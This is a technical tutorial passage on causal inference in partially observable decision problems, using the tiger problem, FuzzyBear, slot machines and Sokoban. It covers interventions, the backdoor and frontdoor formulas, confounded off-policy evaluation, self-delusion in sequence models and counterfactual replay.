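The best three-step policy in the tiger problem has a value of 2.72. The agent listens twice, then opens a door if both growls came from the same side and listens again if they did not. If it had to commit to all three actions in advance, it could do no better than listening three times, for a total of −3. Any fixed sequence that includes opening a door loses 45 on average at that step, because the agent must choose the door before it has heard anything.

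Committing to a sequence of actions means applying do() to all three action nodes. This removes the arrows from the beliefs to the actions, so the agent still hears the growls and updates its belief but can't act on it. Setting a policy replaces the action nodes' tables but keeps the arrows into them. The interventional Q-value combines the two by setting the current action and leaving later actions to the policy. This is why Q*(0.5, do(listen)) is 2.72 with three decisions left, while setting all three actions to "listen" earns −3.

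Fixing the first two actions in advance does not lower the value here, since under the best policy the agent listens twice whatever it hears. The entire difference of 5.72 comes from letting the agent choose its third action.

Listening does not move the tiger. It has an immediate cost of 1, and it can affect later rewards only along the path

listen → sound → belief → later action → later reward

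Breaking any link in this path removes the benefit. The best value falls to −3 if the sounds are random, if the agent never updates its belief, or if someone fixes its third action in advance.

The benefit can also disappear while every arrow remains, because the arrows show only how information could affect the reward. The value of that information depends on the numbers in the tables. If the agent's hearing is 75% accurate, two growls on the same side raise its belief to exactly 0.9, where opening the other door is no better than listening again. At this accuracy or below, the best three-step value is −3. The sounds still change the agent's belief, but never by enough to make a different action worthwhile.

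### Actions that both steer and inform

Control theorists have studied this aspect of actions since about 1960, when Alexander Feldbaum described how a controller must both direct a system and investigate it. An action has a *dual effect* if it influences both the state and how uncertain the controller will be about that state. For example, when the robot in the row of four squares tries to move east, it changes its position and learns about where it is.

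*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) examines nonlinear systems and linear systems with unknown parameters. The best controller for these systems uses *preposterior analysis*, which means that before acting, it accounts for what it might observe and how it would respond to each observation. The Bellman equation on beliefs does this by summing over the possible observations o′, since each leads to a new belief with its own best action.

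*Caution* means avoiding risky actions while uncertain, and *probing* means acting to reduce uncertainty. In the tiger problem, an agent may listen for either reason. With one decision left and a belief of 0.85, it listens purely out of caution, because it can't use what it hears. With three decisions left, it listens first in order to learn where the tiger is.

In some problems, a controller can act optimally by estimating the state and treating the estimate as correct. Control theorists call this property *certainty equivalence*. The classic case is a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, where the controller's actions don't affect the accuracy of its estimates. The tiger problem lacks this property because an agent that treated its best guess as certain would open a door too early.

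An influential 1974 theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse stated that, for systems with linear dynamics and possibly nonlinear measurements, certainty equivalence holds exactly when actions have no dual effect. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) identifies a subtle error in the proof that certainty equivalence rules out a dual effect, and gives a counterexample. An action can therefore change what a controller learns even though the best policy takes no account of this. Similarly, listening with 75% accuracy changes the agent's belief but cannot improve its three-step return.

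### The value of a hidden state

How good is it for the agent if the tiger is on the left? If the agent could see the tiger, it would open the safe door at each of its three decisions and earn 30. An agent that acts on its belief may earn much less. Suppose it has one decision left and the tiger is on the left. Its reward depends on what it believes:

| Belief in "left" | Action | Reward if the tiger is on the left |
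|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | open right | +10 |
| 0.5 | listen | −1 |
| 0.03 | open left | −100 |

The tiger's location does not determine which row applies. Baisero and Amato (2021) show in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that the value of a state alone, V(s), is generally ill-defined for an agent whose actions depend on its history. Calculating V(s) requires the probability of each action in state s, and hence the probability of each history given s. That probability is defined at a given time step, but histories vary in length, and there is no single distribution over histories of all lengths.

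Specifying the time step makes a state's value well-defined, but the value can still be misleading because it averages over agents that have useful information and agents that don't. At the third decision of the best tiger policy, the average reward is 4.72 if the tiger is on the left and, by symmetry, 4.72 if it is on the right. Averaging these values over the agent's belief therefore always gives 4.72, whatever the agent has heard. But the true value is 6.68 after two matching growls and −1 after two conflicting ones.

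Baisero and Amato prove that this kind of bias can occur when an agent behaves differently after two histories with the same belief. An agent that acts only on an exact belief behaves the same way after both histories, but the tiger calculation shows that its state values can also be biased.

Including both the history and the state solves the problem. The history determines how the agent will behave, and the state determines how the environment will respond. If the agent acts only on its belief, the belief can replace the history:

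V_π(b) = Σ_z b(z) V_π(z, b)

At a belief of about 0.97, for example, the two values at the last decision are +10 and −100, and their weighted average is 6.68. Each entry of an alpha-vector is the same kind of value, the expected return for one hidden state when the agent follows a particular plan. The agent can't look up V_π(z, b) while acting because it doesn't know z, but it can average over z using its belief.

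These values are useful in training. *Actor-critic* methods train a policy (the actor) together with a value estimate (the critic) that is used to improve the policy. In a simulator, the critic can have access to the hidden state even if the policy does not, which makes the training *asymmetric*. The finished agent doesn't need the critic, so its policy can still run without the hidden state.

Baisero and Amato compared critics that receive the history, the state or both on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs per method. The state-only critic did well on one task. On the others it failed, settled on a poor policy or became unstable. The critic with both inputs matched or outperformed the other two on every task. In two of the tasks, the agent had to visit a priest to learn which path led to heaven before choosing one, and only the critic with both inputs led to a successful policy.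 The state-only critic assigned the same value to an agent at the fork whether or not it had visited the priest, so its values could not reinforce the visit.

The hidden state also helps when the agent's memory is inexact. For the forgetful agent after one growl on the left, the values of its plan are +7.35 if the tiger is on the left and −16.85 if it is on the right. Averaging them with the correct probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 gives the true value, 3.72, which the equation over beliefs alone did not give. Lambrechts and colleagues explain that this works in general because the environment's state and the agent's internal state together have the Markov property, even when the internal state alone doesn't. For actor-critic methods with linear value estimates, they prove a bound on the error after a finite amount of training. Giving the critic the state removes from this bound the terms that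 arise when the agent's memory fails to distinguish between different beliefs.

Baisero and Amato point out that the value of the history already contains everything needed to improve the policy, so the state doesn't give the critic a better target. They suggest that the true state helps because it acts as a sample from the belief, which is hard to learn from a long history. If so, any other state drawn from the same belief should work equally well.

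The critic may not need the whole state either. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that a critic can use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy's training. It also proposes two tests for choosing a signal, one that designers can run before training and one based on how much the signal improves value predictions. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or outperformed the full state.

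## Learning from data when the belief or its causes are missing

The calculations so far used the environment's probability tables, but a learner often has only a record of past actions and outcomes from which to estimate what an action would do. The estimate can be wrong if a model trained on an agent's own experience leaves out the belief or another internal state that led to the agent's choices, or if the data come from someone who saw more than the learner does.

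### A model that leaves out the agent's internal state

Predicting everything an agent will see takes a lot of computation when its observations are images. Many planning systems therefore learn a *partial model*, which predicts only some quantities, such as rewards, from a starting point and a sequence of actions. MuZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, go, chess and shogi, plans with one. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) showed that partial models can make a causal error.

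In the FuzzyBear example, an agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 1/2. It can hug the bear or run away. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. In a second version, the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6.

Suppose the agent has learned to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies, but acts at random 10% of the time to explore. It then hugs 95% of the teddy bears it meets and 5% of the grizzlies. A partial model that includes only the actions and the reward learns the average reward for "visit forest, hug", and 95% of those hugs went to teddy bears.

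| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Visit the forest and hug, as estimated from the agent's record | 0.925 |
| Visit the forest and hug whichever bear appears | 0.25 |
| Visit the forest and respond to the bear in the best way | 0.5 |
| Stay at home | 0.6 |

With less exploration, the first figure approaches 1. A planner that relies on it sends the agent into the forest, where it can earn at most 0.5, even though it should stay at home. The causal value of the fixed plan, 0.25, leads to the right decision here. But if staying at home earned 0.4, that value would wrongly keep the agent there, because it doesn't account for the agent's ability to look at the bear before acting.

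This example is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's conclusion that an agent learning online isn't confounded, even though all the data are the agent's own. Their argument applies only if the learner conditions on the causes of its actions. The FuzzyBear agent has access to those causes, since it saw the bear, but its model omits them.

The same thing happens in the tiger problem if a model leaves out the belief node. The agent with the 0.95 threshold completes the sequence "listen, listen, open right" only after two growls on the left, so the last action averages about +6.7 in its record, instead of the −45 it would average under a fixed plan.

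### The backdoor formula

Random behaviour would remove the error, since the agent's choices would then contain no information about the bear. But a random agent may need an enormous amount of data before it reaches the interesting parts of a complex environment. A model that predicts every observation in full would also remove the error, but it requires the computation that partial models are meant to avoid.

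Rezende and colleagues instead add one small variable, I, to the model. The designer of a program can inspect every step between its internal state and its action, and can pick an I through which all the state's influence on the action passes. One choice is the agent's *intended* action, the one it selected before random exploration may have replaced it.

Let u stand for everything the model leaves out, including the bear and the agent's internal state. Then u affects I, I affects the action A, and both u and A affect the outcome Y:

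1. The product formula gives P(u, i, a, y) = P(u) P(i | u) P(a | i) P(y | a, u).
2. Setting A = a removes the factor P(a | i), which leaves P(u, i, y | do(a)) = P(u) P(i | u) P(y | a, u).
3. By Bayes' rule, P(u) P(i | u) = P(i) P(u | i). Once i is known, the action contains no further information about u, so P(u | i) = P(u | i, a).
4. Summing over u turns P(u | i, a) P(y | a, u) into P(y | i, a).
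5. Summing over i gives the result:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_i P(i) P(y | i, a)

This is the *backdoor formula*, named after the paths that connect the action to the outcome through an arrow pointing into the action. Ordinary conditioning weights the same terms by P(i | a) instead of P(i), giving P(y | a) = Σ_i P(i | a) P(y | i, a), and so includes the evidence that the action gives about its causes.

In FuzzyBear, the agent intends to hug exactly when it meets a teddy bear. Hugging earns 1 when the agent intended to hug and −0.5 when it intended to run, so the formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. The −0.5 value comes entirely from exploration. If the agent never hugged a bear it intended to run from, P(y | i, a) would be undefined for that case.

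To evaluate a policy ψ that responds to i, one averages over its actions as well:

P(y | do(ψ)) = Σ_i P(i) Σ_a ψ(a | i) P(y | i, a)

A policy that follows the intention earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so a planner with this model correctly leaves the agent at home.

In the tiger problem, the belief can serve as I. After listening twice, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97, 0.5 or 0.03, with probabilities 0.3725, 0.255 and 0.3725. Opening the right-hand door is worth 6.68, −45 and −96.68 respectively, and the weighted average is −45, which is correct. If the agent follows its own rule instead, the average is 4.72. This works even if the belief is inexact, as long as it is the action's only cause.

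A more detailed I lets the model evaluate more policies, but the model has to learn to predict I. The agent's full internal state would allow the widest range of policies, but it is hard to predict if it is a long list of numbers. The intended action is easy to predict and keeps a search tree small. The probabilities that the policy assigns to each action fall between these two options. The model can evaluate only policies that depend on the starting point, the actions so far and I. Testing a policy that depends on anything else requires new data.

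### Tests in simple games and a 3D maze

Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for FuzzyBear and calculated what a perfectly trained model would learn from each one's data. The best value found with the causal model was never below that of the policy that produced the data, and the agent could always achieve it in the real environment. The non-causal model became less realistic as the policy generating its data improved.

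The causal model could learn even from a bad policy. If an agent reliably intends to hug grizzlies and run from teddy bears, a planner can reverse those intentions and earn a reward of 0.5. A random agent's intentions contain no information about the bear, so the best plan is to always hug, which earns 0.25.

In the version with the option to stay at home, they trained agents entirely inside learned models, using data from an agent that visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there with probability 0.9. Over 50 runs, the agent trained in the non-causal model earned less than 0.6, while its model predicted more than 0.6. The agent trained in the causal model earned the full 0.6, as its model predicted.

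The next experiment used MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man in which the ghosts move at random. Games began with two ghosts and lasted up to 3,000 steps. All the models learned from data produced by one pretrained policy, so differences in exploration could not explain the results. The causal model's extra variable was the intended action. Over at least eight runs per method, the non-causal model led to clearly lower scores than the causal model under two kinds of tree search. One of these, Monte Carlo tree search, found a much better policy than the pretrained one when it used the causal model.

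The last test used a T-shaped 3D maze, with food placed at random in the left or right arm. Here the extra variable was the probabilities the policy assigned to its actions. The causal model generated food at the end of about half its simulated runs, which matches the random placement. The non-causal model generated food too often, as if walking to one side made food appear there.

MuZero did surprisingly well in these random environments even with a non-causal model. Its value estimate for the first action is correct because the model's input includes the agent's present state. Only the estimates further down the search tree are confounded, so the error has less effect on searches that rely heavily on the first estimate. The MiniPacman results are a better guide to whether the correction is worth making, because the bears were designed to expose the problem.

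### Data from an agent that saw more

In a *confounded decision process*, hidden variables influence both the recorded actions and what happens next. Schulte and Poupart take an example from earlier work on driving data collected by drone. Drivers brake when the tail lights of the car ahead signal that it is braking, but the footage doesn't show the lights. Braking in the footage therefore tends to come just before close calls, and a learner could conclude that braking is dangerous.

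In FuzzyBear, the designer could recover the missing variable from the agent's own program. Here the learner can't look inside the drivers' heads, and collecting more footage doesn't help. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* makes the point with a choice between two slot machines, in which two different environments generate the same record. Setting the gap between the machines to 0.1 gives these figures:

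| | Machine 0 | Machine 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded plays | 20% | 80% |
| Average reward in the record | 0 | 0.375 |
| Reward after do(play), if a hidden cause affects choice and reward | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Reward after do(play), if there is no hidden cause | 0 | 0.375 |

Machine 0 is better in one environment and machine 1 is better in the other, but no statistical test on the record can distinguish the two environments. The same problem arises over many steps, because for any decision process that may have hidden causes of this kind, there is another with the same recorded transitions and rewards but different effects of actions. The record can have the Markov property in both processes, so checking for that property doesn't reveal the confounding.

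Standard methods for evaluating a new policy from old data assume the problem away. *Inverse propensity weighting*, for example, multiplies each recorded return by

π(a | history) / P(a | history)

for every action taken, where π is the new policy and P is the frequency in the data. Returns that the new policy would produce more often then count for more. This works if the recorded history contains every cause of the actions except independent random noise, and if every action that the new policy may take has a positive probability in the data. Applied to the slot machines, it estimates a reward of 0 for machine 0, even when the true figure is 0.4.

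The backdoor formula would correct for the confounding, but only if the learner observes something that separates the action from its hidden causes. Schulte and Poupart's coach example is confounded because the match data don't include the players' health, so the learner can't adjust for it.

The objection is weaker if the data include a variable that the learner can't observe when acting. A coach might have last season's medical records without knowing how anyone feels during a match. If injured players had taken half of their close-range chances, adjusting for health would correct the observed scoring rate of 1/3 to 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4, the rate for an ordered shot. This adjustment requires match data that include some shots by injured players.

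The learner also doesn't always need data on every cause of the action. Over several steps, the *sequential backdoor condition* holds if the recorded history blocks every backdoor path from each action to the reward, once later actions follow the new policy. A hidden cause of an action is harmless if it can reach the reward only through variables in that history. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* recommends checking this condition on a causal graph, because experts can debate individual arrows more easily than a blanket assumption of no confounding.

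When the causes are missing from the data as well, the objection holds against the backdoor formula. The other remedies use different information.

### An observed step between action and outcome

In a variant of the earlier zookeeper example, the doors open by levers. The zookeeper knows where the tiger is and always pulls the lever for the safe door, but the mechanism is faulty and opens the other door 5% of the time. The learner has a record of which lever the zookeeper pulled, which door opened and the reward, but not of where the tiger was.

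In this record, pulling the right-hand lever earns 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5 on average. A visitor who knows nothing about the tiger and pulls that lever will lose 45. The learner can work this out by breaking the effect into two parts. Nothing hidden influences both the lever and the fault, so P(door | lever) already describes the effect of the lever on the door. The door and the reward do have a backdoor path, door ← lever ← tiger → reward, but it runs through the lever, which the learner can see. Applying the backdoor formula to this second part and then combining the two gives the *frontdoor formula*:

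E[R | do(a)] = Σ_d P(d | a) Σ_a′ P(a′) E[R | d, a′]

Here a is the lever, d is the door that opens, and a′ runs over both levers. When the right-hand door opened, the reward was always +10 if the zookeeper had pulled the right-hand lever and always −100 if the zookeeper had pulled the left-hand one. The zookeeper pulled each lever half the time, so the inner average for the right-hand door is −45. It is also −45 for the left-hand door, so the final answer is −45.

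The learner never observes the tiger or any direct sign of its location. But the formula requires that the fault be unrelated to the tiger and that the lever affect the reward only through the door. If the zookeeper sometimes held the wrong door shut, the tiger's location would influence which door opened, and the formula would fail. The calculation also needs the fault, because with perfect levers the record would contain no case of a door opening after a pull on the other lever.

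### Noisy substitutes for the hidden state

A POMDP's observations are imperfect evidence about the hidden state, so a learner can use them as *proxies* for it. Conditioning on a noisy proxy as if it were the hidden state removes only part of the bias. With two proxies, the learner can often estimate how noisy they are and correct for the noise.

Suppose the zookeeper opens the doors by hand and picks the safe one 90% of the time. The average recorded reward for opening the right-hand door is −1. For each round, the learner also has two recordings of growls, made before the door opened, and each indicates the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time. The zookeeper ignores them. Given the tiger's location, the recordings are independent of each other and of the zookeeper's choice.

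The learner looks for a score g for each value of the second recording, such that the average score equals the average reward whatever the first recording was. For rounds in which the right-hand door opened, the record gives two equations:

| First recording | Chance that the second is "left" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.837 | 7.9 |
| right | 0.580 | −32.5 |

0.837 g(left) + 0.163 g(right) = 7.9

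0.580 g(left) + 0.420 g(right) = −32.5

The solution is about g(left) = 33.6 and g(right) = −123.6. Neither is a possible reward. They exaggerate the difference between the tiger's two locations by just enough to make up for the errors in the second recording. Across all rounds, whatever the zookeeper did, the second recording is "left" half the time, so

E[R | do(open right)] = 0.5 × 33.6 + 0.5 × (−123.6) = −45

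The first recording gives the learner two mixtures of "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right". Scores that match the reward in both mixtures must match it for each location separately, and so for the equal mixture that an uninformed visitor faces.

*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019) brought this idea to POMDPs and tested it in a small tabular environment. It also proposed *decoupled* POMDPs, which separate the unobserved factors from the rest of the state to make evaluation easier. According to *A Spectral Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation for POMDPs* (2021), the 2019 method uses the previous and current observations as the two proxies. It requires these observations to be independent given the hidden state, and the matrix of probabilities of the current observation given the previous one to be invertible for every action.

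In the tiger example, the probabilities in the table make up that matrix. If the recordings were right only half the time, the matrix's columns would be identical, the two equations would have the same left-hand side, and the learner could not solve for g. Recordings that are 55% accurate are enough in principle, but the gap between the two scores grows from 157 to 1,100, so small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the answer. The proxies also need at least as many distinct values as the hidden state, so two kinds of growl would not be enough for three possible locations.

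Later methods use different proxies. *A Spectral Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation for POMDPs* also considers longer sequences of past and future observations. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (2022) uses a separate variable that correlates with the reward and that the action cannot affect, such as another feature of the environment. Two earlier methods used part of the current observation instead, which requires the proxies to capture everything about the hidden state. With a separate proxy, part of the state can be observed directly, and the method can evaluate stochastic policies.

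Proxies therefore only partly answer the objection to adjustment. The learner does not need to observe the hidden state, but it must know that the proxies are related to that state in the right way. For example, if the zookeeper had listened to one of the recordings, the learner would have to treat that recording differently.

### A range instead of an estimate

A learner with no suitable mediator or proxies can still limit how large the bias might be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward of an action splits into two parts:

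E[R | do(a)] = P(a) E[R | a] + (1 − P(a)) × (average reward that a would have given in the other cases)

The record supplies everything except the last average, which must lie between 0 and 1. The true value is therefore at least P(a) E[R | a] and at most P(a) E[R | a] + 1 − P(a). For the slot machines, the range is 0 to 0.8 for machine 0 and 0.3 to 0.5 for machine 1, and both ranges contain the true value in both environments. The coach sees half of the players near the goal shoot and half of those score, so the range for an ordered shot is 1/4 to 3/4. The true value is 1/4, the lower end of that range.

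Ranges this wide often overlap, so they don't show which action is best. They are more useful to a learner that can then experiment. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* tests a standard trial-and-error algorithm that treats 5,000 confounded records as its own experiments. The algorithm favoured the worse machine, and 10,000 further plays only just corrected the bias. Without the records, the same algorithm soon found the better machine.

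A third version starts from the ranges and keeps its optimistic estimate for each machine within them. It can almost ignore any machine whose upper limit is below what the best machine really pays. Machine 1 doesn't qualify here, because its upper limit is 0.5 and machine 0 pays only 0.4. If machine 1 really paid 0.15, its upper limit would be 0.35, and the learner would need very few plays to rule it out. The same work extends the ranges to sequences of decisions.

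### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A model can predict its training data perfectly and still go wrong when it starts to act. A year after the FuzzyBear work, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) described how this happens in sequence models, which predict the next item from everything before it. Its first example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices and results, but not told where the prize was, will correctly predict that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

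When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random, as its predictions suggest, and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. The right probability is 1/2, because the model's own choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a *self-delusion*.

Let θ be what the expert knows. After an action a and an observation o, the two ways of updating are:

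P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The first is correct when the model watches the expert, and the second when the model itself acts. The extra factor, P(a | θ), is the expert's policy. In the standard belief update, the policy cancels because the agent can't see the hidden state. A model trained on the expert's behaviour has learned a policy that doesn't cancel, and wrongly applies it to its own actions.

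The error can outweigh real evidence. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to about 0.08. But if the model treats its own choice as an expert's, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by six, while the loss only divides them by three. The probability rises to 0.33, and the model becomes more likely to play machine 3 again.

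Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each kind of update. When the model treated its past actions as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why the results differed.

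Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can make the same error. People who write that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers usually know the menu, so in human text the statement is good evidence of what the restaurant serves. If a model trained on that text guesses "cheeseburgers" and that guess becomes part of its input, the model may treat the guess as confirmed and return to it even after a customer has corrected it. Training the model on large amounts of its own text would reinforce the mistake. The effect should be small when the conversation makes the hidden facts clear. They support this part of their argument with an imagined dialogue, not with measurements on a real model.

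A related problem can arise when a system learns from records of actions and returns, and then chooses the actions that are most probable given a high return. In FuzzyBear, a reward of 1 occurs only after hugging a teddy bear, so a system that conditions on a reward of 1 would go to the forest, even though conditioning has no effect on which bear is there.

The proposed remedy is to change the training so that the model chooses its own action at each step and stores it in memory. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what they would have done in the same situation, and the training rewards the model for giving that action a high probability. Because the model chose without knowing θ, its past actions contain no hidden information about θ, and it learns not to treat them as evidence.

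This requires an expert who is available during training. With only a fixed set of demonstrations, the method fails once the model departs from the recorded action, because the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another demonstration that contains the chosen action doesn't help, since the prize may have been in a different box. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem in 2021 and concluded that a solution would need assumptions about the hidden cause. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* expresses such assumptions as a causal graph and gives a complete graphical test for when a learner can match an expert's performance by copying, when the two observe different things.

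## Counterfactual questions about past actions

A record of an agent's behaviour shows what followed the actions it took. A *counterfactual* question is about what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. A causal Bayesian network doesn't always determine the answer, even if every arrow and table is correct. The tables give the frequency of each outcome over many occasions, but they don't specify whether the chance events of one occasion would have turned out the same way after a different action.

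### Two models with the same tables

In the tiger problem, opening either door starts a new round with the tiger behind a random door. Suppose the agent opens the left-hand door and the next round starts with the tiger on the left. Where would the tiger have been if the agent had opened the right-hand door? Imagine that a zookeeper places the tiger by tossing a coin, using one of two rules:

| Coin | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
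|---|---|---|
| Heads | tiger on the left | tiger behind the door the agent just opened |
| Tails | tiger on the right | tiger behind the other door |

Under both rules, the tiger is on each side half the time, whichever door the agent opened. The coin must have landed heads in the round we observed. If the agent had opened the right-hand door instead, the tiger would still have been on the left under rule 1 but on the right under rule 2. No experiment can tell the rules apart if the coin stays hidden, because the agent can open only one door per toss.

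A *structural causal model* (SCM) supplies the missing detail. It replaces each node's table with a function, X = f(pa, U), where pa stands for the values of the node's parents and U is a *background variable* with no parents of its own. All the randomness lies in the background variables, so their values determine everything else. The old table entries are sums over them:

P(x | pa) = Σ_{u: f(pa, u) = x} P(u)

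For the growl, U can be a random number between 0 and 1, and the sound comes from the tiger's true side if U is below 0.85. The belief node needs no background variable because its table is already deterministic. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) shows that one can rewrite any POMDP in this form.

This is difficult because many SCMs fit the same tables, as the two rules do. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) notes that counterfactual inference requires knowing both the decision process and its SCM, which people rarely do.

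### Update, set, predict

Answering a counterfactual question with a structural causal model (SCM) takes three steps. Suppose an agent hears one growl on the left, opens the right-hand door and gets a reward of −100. The counterfactual question is what reward it would have got by opening the left-hand door.

1. Update the probabilities of the background variables, using everything observed. The reward shows that the tiger was on the right, so the growl was one of the misleading 15%.
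2. Set the action to "open left" and keep the updated probabilities.
3. Predict the outcome. The left-hand door was safe, so the reward would have been +10.

The zookeeper's rule doesn't matter here, because the tiger was already in place when the agent chose. The answer of +10 is correct for that occasion, but before the agent opened a door, the expected reward from opening the left one was 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 100 = −83.5. The agent therefore should not open the left door the next time it hears a single growl on the left.

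The first step is usually called *abduction*. Schulte and Poupart match it with the POMDP belief update, since both use Bayes' rule to infer something unobserved and then predict from the result. But a belief uses only the evidence available when the agent acts, whereas abduction can also use what happened later. In the earlier example, a robot starts in square one, two or four of a row with equal probability and tries to move east. After two attempts without seeing the goal, the probability that it *started* in square four is 0.74, although its belief at the start was 1/3.

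Abduction also covers more variables than a belief, which is only about the hidden state. A counterfactual may depend on the zookeeper's coin flip, the error in a particular growl or the random number that made the agent explore.

The updated probabilities are the analyst's and shouldn't go into the agent's belief node. If the analyst replays the round with a different policy, the belief node must be updated from the growls in the replay, as in a real round. Otherwise the replayed agent would know where the tiger was and earn rewards that no executable policy could earn.

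### What-if questions and hindsight questions

Let Y_â be the outcome that would have followed if the action had been â. Schulte and Poupart distinguish two questions about an agent that was in situation x and chose a:

- A *what-if* question ignores the actual outcome: P(Y_â | x, a).
- A *hindsight* question also uses the actual outcome y: P(Y_â | x, a, y).

In this case, the coach can see that a player is close to the goal but can't see the player's health. As before, players shoot only when they are close and healthy. The last column of the table is for the version in which health affects the decision to shoot but not the chance of scoring.

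| Probability of scoring from close range | Health affects scoring | Health does not affect scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The coach sees a shot | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The coach orders a shot | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The coach sees a player not shoot, and asks what a shot would have done | 0 | 1/2 |

The counterfactual probability is 0 because a player who doesn't shoot from close range must be injured and would not have scored by shooting. The three figures in the middle column are consistent. Half of the players close to the goal shoot and score with probability 1/2, while the other half don't shoot and would never score if they did. Ordering all of them to shoot therefore gives an average scoring probability of 1/4.

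The difference persists over several steps. The policy of shooting half the time from close range has an interventional value of 1/6, but its value is 0 for a player the coach has just seen not shoot.

The gambler who should play whichever machine feels less attractive also answers a what-if question, where *a* is the intended action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* extends this idea to sequences of actions, using policies that choose each action based on the current state and the action the agent was about to take.

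Now suppose the learner is the player, who knows their own health, so nothing is confounded. A healthy player close to the goal shoots and scores. The goalkeeper must therefore be injured, so the probability of scoring with a shot from that position rises from 1/2 to 1. Likewise, if the player holds back and the team scores at the next step, a shot at the first opportunity would have scored too.

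Hindsight also changes the value of the alternatives. Not shooting is normally worth 1/4 to this player, because the team keeps its position half the time and scores on half of those occasions. After a goal, the hindsight value of not having shot is 1/2, since the next shot would certainly go in. After a miss, it is 0, because the goalkeeper must be healthy.

### Which answers reduce to conditional probabilities

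Schulte and Poupart prove that the answers to what-if questions equal ordinary conditional probabilities if the observations are action-sufficient. Let x give the values of all the action's parents, including the belief but possibly excluding a noise variable U_A that affects only the action. No variable in x may be an effect of the action. Let u stand for all other background variables.

1. Once x is known, the recorded action a depends only on U_A. It therefore contains no information about u, and P(u | x, a) = P(u | x).
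2. Setting the action to â cuts the only arrow out of U_A, so the outcome is a function of u and â, written Y(u, â).
3. Adding up the values of u that lead to y gives P(Y_â = y | x, a) = Σ_{u: Y(u, â) = y} P(u | x, a) = Σ_{u: Y(u, â) = y} P(u | x) = P(y | x, do(â)).
4. By the earlier lemma on seeing and setting actions, this equals P(y | x, â), provided that â has a positive probability in situation x.

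The coach's what-if answer of 0 doesn't contradict this result. The coach can't see health, which is a parent of the action and also affects scoring, so the first step fails.

A hindsight question replaces P(u | x, a) with P(u | x, a, y), and the proof fails because the outcome y contains information about u. The player's goal is a counterexample because its hindsight probability is 1 but its conditional probability is 1/2.

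We can still work out the player's answer from the network's tables by first inferring the goalkeeper's health and then predicting the shot. This works because everyone's health and position determine a shot's result, so the network is already an SCM. The method doesn't work in general, as the zookeeper's coin example shows. Nothing there is confounded, but the two rules have identical tables and give opposite answers, so no formula that uses only the tables can be right for both. An agent learning online can therefore answer what-if questions from its own records, but to answer hindsight questions it generally also needs assumptions about the underlying functions.

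### Learning from replayed episodes

Replaying past episodes with different actions is one way to get more training data out of them. An ordinary simulator draws the background variables afresh each time, while a replay infers them from a real episode. If the model is perfect, this makes no difference on average. Interventions don't affect background variables, and averaging their updated probabilities over all the episodes that could occur gives back the original ones:

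Σ_y P(y) P(u | y) = P(u)

For the healthy player, goals and misses are equally likely, so the hindsight values of not shooting average to 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4, which is the ordinary value. A learner that replayed only the episodes with goals would estimate this value as 1/2.

Buesing and colleagues argue that replays help when the rules of an environment are easy to model but its starting conditions are not. They tested this on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Each level was a 10 × 10 grid with three boxes, and an episode lasted 50 steps. At each step, every tile outside a small window around the agent appeared empty with probability 0.9, so the agent had to combine observations over tens of steps. The agent received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for removing one, and a further 10 for solving the level.

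The model had the true rules for movement, observations and rewards, and had to learn only what starting levels look like. This is hard because every level is solvable, which constrains the whole grid. Buesing and colleagues trained separate networks to generate a starting level from the first 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 steps of an episode played by a random policy. They then estimated the returns of three policies, from almost perfect to almost random, on more than 100,000 generated levels.

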